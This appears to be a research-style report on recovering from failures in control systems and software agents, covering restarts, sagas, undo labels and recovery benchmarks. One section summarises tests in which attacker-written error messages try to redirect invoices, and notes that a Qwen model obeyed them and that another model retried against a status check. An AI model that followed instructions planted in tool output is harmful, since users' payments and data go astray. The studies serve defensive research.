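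In the attack tests, the researchers disabled the helicopter's main controller, fed it false sensor values, and switched off the motors immediately after every restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. In the warehouse, they ran both heaters at full power with the outside temperature at 45°C, and the computer restarted before the room reached 30°C. The guarantee comes from the calculation, so these tests mainly show that the design works on real hardware. They also show a drawback, because the helicopter stayed in the air but made no progress along its path when the attack on the motors resumed after every restart.

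### What a restart leaves in place

A restart removes whatever an intruder has put in the computer's memory but not the weakness that let the intruder in, so the same attack can begin again once the connections open.

Abdi and colleagues' schedule protects the machine anyway, because every window allows for an immediate attack. Restarting at fixed intervals without calculating a window is less reliable. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that this can help or harm, depending on how quickly attacks succeed. In an invented example, an attack has a 1% chance of causing damage in its first 20 minutes and a 60% chance over 10 hours if uninterrupted. Restarting every 20 minutes turns this into 30 short attempts and lowers the chance of damage to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If the attack instead has a 5% chance in the first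 20 minutes and almost none afterwards, restarts raise the total from about 5% to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *YOLO*, which resets a system every few seconds, also changes the software's layout each time, so an attacker can't simply repeat what worked before.

The stored copy of the software must also be clean. *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker's changes to the operating system or application code can survive a reboot, and proposes checking the code as the computer starts. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that an attack that stays hidden long enough may reach the stored copy too.

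The clean copy of a learned model may itself be faulty. If the model gives bad advice because of how its developers trained it, a restart loads the same weights and produces the same advice, though the schedule still keeps the tank from overflowing.

Restarting a program doesn't stop the physical process either. In the drone design from *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023), the motors hold their last command while the software reloads, and an attacker may have chosen that command. The time under unknown control is therefore the period between restarts plus the reload time. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) defines recovery by the physical state alone, so a rebooted car still heading for a wall has not recovered.

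To restore a physical system, a controller first needs an estimate of its current state, which is hard to get if bad sensor readings contributed to the problem. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (2018) starts from an older state that is still trustworthy and calculates forward. Suppose it can take 5 minutes to detect that a tank's gauge has been falsified. The controller discards the last 5 minutes of readings and uses the one before them, which was 4 cm above target. Since then, the valve has added 24 cm and the pump has removed 10 cm, so the level should now be 18 cm above target. If rain and demand can move the level by up to 3 cm a minute, it is actually between 3 and 33 cm above target. Detecting the falsified gauge within 2 minutes would reduce the uncertainty from 15 cm either way to 6 cm.

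*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) describes a method that searches for a recovery path to a region where the attack has no effect, and rejects paths that pass through states where the attacker could interfere again.

### Undoing what software has done

Software can send a payment almost instantly, which leaves no time to notice a mistake. *Delayed commitment* creates that time by holding an action before it takes effect. For example, Maria's assistant could hold emails in an outbox. If she checks the outbox once an hour and needs a minute to cancel a message, every email, good or bad, must wait more than 61 minutes.

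Databases hold changes back in a similar way. A *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Until the database *commits* the group, it can discard all the changes, and no one will have relied on them.

This doesn't work well for a task that involves several companies and lasts for days, because a bank won't keep a payment provisional while a builder finds a free date. The *saga* pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, splits a long task into small transactions and pairs each one with a *compensating action* that counteracts it without erasing it. If a later transaction fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

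Suppose Maria's assistant has rewritten a draft letter, paid €480 to the wrong builder, and emailed her bank statement to a stranger.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten draft | Discard the changes | Restore the old version | Nothing, if nobody has used the new one |
| €480 payment | Cancel it | Ask for a refund | Fees, and several days without the money |
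| Bank statement sent to a stranger | Delete it from the outbox | Change the account number | The stranger still knows what it said |

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labels that software can read before an agent acts. They separate effects that can be reversed exactly, compensated for, recovered from with difficulty, or not undone at all. Its experiments confirmed several of the labels' assumptions but found an exception when merging two versions in Git, a program that stores past versions of files. Whether an action in a web browser could be undone sometimes depended on the browser. In replayed records, one change to the permission rules improved their coverage, but harmless tasks then needed slightly more approvals.

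The same paper argues that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way to do so. Restoring must not destroy later work. If a colleague corrected Maria's draft on Wednesday, going back to Tuesday's version would delete the corrections. An undo command also can't reverse effects that have already left the system.

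Several systems from 2025 and 2026 plan for undoing an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM generates a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS saves the state before each group of changes, logs its actions, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse the group. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving anything. When a language model writes the recovery steps, as in SagaLLM, they are untrusted advice too, and this inspection lets a person notice that a step is missing or wrong.

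Testing recovery separately from task performance is also useful, because an agent may do its task well and still be poor at repairing a mistake. *UndoBench* (2026) measures the two this way, but warns that a high score with one fault at a time doesn't guarantee resilience when failures spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing effects outside the agent is rarer still.

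### When the recovery message is bad advice

An agent can also do harm while trying to recover. Suppose it asks a service to send an invoice and gets only an error message. The service may have rejected the request, may have sent the invoice but lost the reply, or may still be working on it. The customer may get two invoices if the agent tries again, or none if it gives up. An attacker may also have written part of the error message, such as a suggestion to use a different address.

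*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tests how agents respond to a message it treats as untrusted. It records what the agent proposes, what the software allows and what finally happens. This avoids counting a run as a success when the agent completed the task but also did something harmful. In 12 older records from a Qwen model, a simpler score that checked only whether the right invoice existed gave 10 successes. Two of those runs had also sent an invoice to the attacker's address, so the correct number was 8.

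His main tests use simulated invoices, support tickets and payments. The first action is missing, complete or still in progress, and the error message is neutral or malicious. Malicious messages contain instructions to change the destination, act on the wrong item, label a retry as a new request, or reverse an action that the user wanted. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, each ran 864 episodes with the original instructions and 864 more with two sentences added to them.

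Neither model proposed a harmful action, but when the first action was missing, they completed it correctly in only 39 of 576 cases under the original instructions. Those instructions asked for "exactly one" action, which the models could take to mean one attempt. Two added sentences explained that it meant one final result and told the agent to check the status of the first request and retry only if that request was missing. With these sentences, the models completed the action correctly in all 576 cases.

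Retinraj then tested the two sentences separately, always with the first action missing. The table shows how often the models completed it.

| Added to the instructions | Sol, all messages | Luna, neutral message | Luna, malicious message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 144 | 9 of 72 | 1 of 72 |
| What "exactly one" means | 144 of 144 | 70 of 72 | 62 of 72 |
| How to check and retry | 144 of 144 | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
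| Both | 144 of 144 | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

Malicious messages made Luna leave more tasks unfinished, even though it never followed them. Without the instructions for checking, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower with a malicious message than with a neutral one. The difference is weak evidence of a general effect because the tasks came from only eight templates. Retinraj allowed for this and found that differences as large as the one in the second row would often arise by chance.

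The absence of harmful actions is hard to interpret. Stronger attacks also failed in 648 episodes with six OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the agents in those episodes had exact instructions for recovering. In the older Qwen records, a model obeyed such messages. Retinraj also cites another 2026 test, VATS, in which models followed instructions planted in error messages 50% of the time on average. Because the newer models never attempted anything harmful, his tests couldn't measure whether any of the protective software works.

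### What a truthful status check adds

To make retries safe, a service can attach a *key* to each request, a label that lets it recognise a repeat. If the agent retries with the same key, the service should ignore the second request. This works only if the service reserves the key as soon as the first request arrives. Some services might instead check only whether a request with that key has already been completed. If the first request passes this check but is then delayed, the retry passes too, because the first is not yet complete, and the service carries out both.

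Retinraj examined every sequence of up to four agent actions in his simulation, 25,209 for each combination of service and rule. One rule requires every retry to use the original key. The stricter rule also requires a status check showing that the first request is missing.

| How the service behaves | Sequences with duplicates, original key only | Sequences with duplicates, key and status check |
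|---|---|---|
| Reserves the key at once | 0 | 0 |
| Checks keys only on arrival, reports status truthfully | 4,110 | 0 |
| Checks keys only on arrival, reports "missing" while the request is in progress | 4,110 | 171 |

These counts show that an accurate status check can compensate for a weak service, and that an inaccurate one can allow a duplicate even under the stricter rule. They are counts of possible sequences, so they don't measure how often duplicates would happen in use.

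Agents don't always act on the check's result. In six episodes, the check showed that the first request was still in progress, and Luna proposed a retry anyway. The software blocked five of the retries, and the service identified the sixth as a repeat. When Retinraj replayed the same six sequences on the weaker service with accurate status reports, all six produced duplicates under the rule that fixes only the key, and none did under the stricter rule.

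Retinraj also quotes results from LIMBO, another 2026 test, that support the same conclusion. Agents caused duplicates 0.5% of the time when an immediate check revealed that a request with a lost reply had gone through, and 56% of the time when the request was still in progress. LIMBO also includes a proof that checking alone can't prevent every duplicate unless there is a limit on how long a request can remain in progress. If a service guarantees that every request succeeds or expires within 5 minutes, an agent can wait 5 minutes, check, and then retry safely.

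Checking added little time in these tests. With both sentences included, the median episode took 0.6 seconds longer for Luna and 1.4 seconds longer for Sol, mainly because the models finished tasks they had previously abandoned.

### Repairing what happened outside

Suppose a bank discovers that its credit model has scored some applicants wrongly for ten days. It can put last month's model back in a few minutes, but the people it refused still have no loan. If the bank recorded which version scored each applicant, it can run the old model on the 2,000 affected files. It might find that 140 decisions change, and it can then write to those applicants. Without the record, it would have to reopen every recent file or wait for complaints. *Always-On Agents* makes the same point about software agents, which can't find the consequences of an action later if they don't record them when they act.

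Even with good records, some of the 140 will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank can compensate them for the extra interest, but it can't give back a house that someone else has since bought.

Bad data may also damage the system again after it is restored. The bank's records now include ten days of wrong decisions, and the next model may learn from them. An agent's memory carries the same risk if it stored a false account number before anyone noticed. Abdi and colleagues advise against designs that need saved data from a compromised controller after a restart, because the corrupted values can undo the recovery.

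### When to follow the source again

On the Boeing's flight before the Lion Air accident, the captain switched the stabilizer motor back on and the same problem returned almost immediately, because the sensor was still wrong. A source should therefore get its authority back only after something relevant has changed, ideally because someone has found and removed the cause. If nobody can find the cause, the operator can reduce the source's permitted authority to a level at which a repeat of the failure would be tolerable.

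The system also needs enough room to survive another mistake. Abdi and colleagues' timer enforces this by keeping the main controller off until the safety window is longer than a restart. For the tank, the water must be far enough below the rim that the valve could fill at full speed until the next check and still leave time for the pump to start.

A repaired source should handle the case it got wrong without failing at cases it used to get right. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) turns this into a strict test for simulated humanoid robots. When a robot falls after a push, the method searches for a correction and a rule for when to apply it. It accepts the correction only if the robot now recovers from that push by itself and exactly repeats a stored set of earlier successes.

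Over four series of two updates, the robots recovered from 62 more of 192 pushes that the method had not trained on, and lost none of the original controller's successes. Without the strict rule, they would have recovered from another 33 pushes, but failed on 11 others in that group and on 8 of the protected cases. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how serious a failure would be. An operator who is returning authority after an accident will probably prefer it. But repeating old successes does not guarantee success in situations outside the stored set.

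New trials help with that, though it takes many of them to show that failures are rare. If a source makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Retinraj uses this formula to show that 72 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.1%, and 108 with up to 2.7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use. A source that gives good advice until a storm comes would pass all of them, just as it could gain a high self-tuning trust weight. The check used to judge the trials should be independent of the source, so the tank's owner should compare the advice with the float gauge, not with the model's own account of what went wrong.

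The operator can return authority gradually to limit what the trials have to prove. At first, the tank's model might only display its advice while the valve follows its old rule. The model could then control the valve with a cap of 1 cm a minute, which is safe in dry weather with a check every 58 minutes. A cap of 3 cm a minute would require a check every 18 minutes, and the full 6 would require one every 8. An owner who can't check that often shouldn't restore the full range, even if the model's record is good.

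Actions that can't be undone need a separate decision, because a secret stays disclosed even if the cap was small. Maria could let her assistant write drafts again the same day, and let it send routine emails after she has checked them in the outbox for a few weeks. She might reasonably keep personally approving every message that contains a bank statement.
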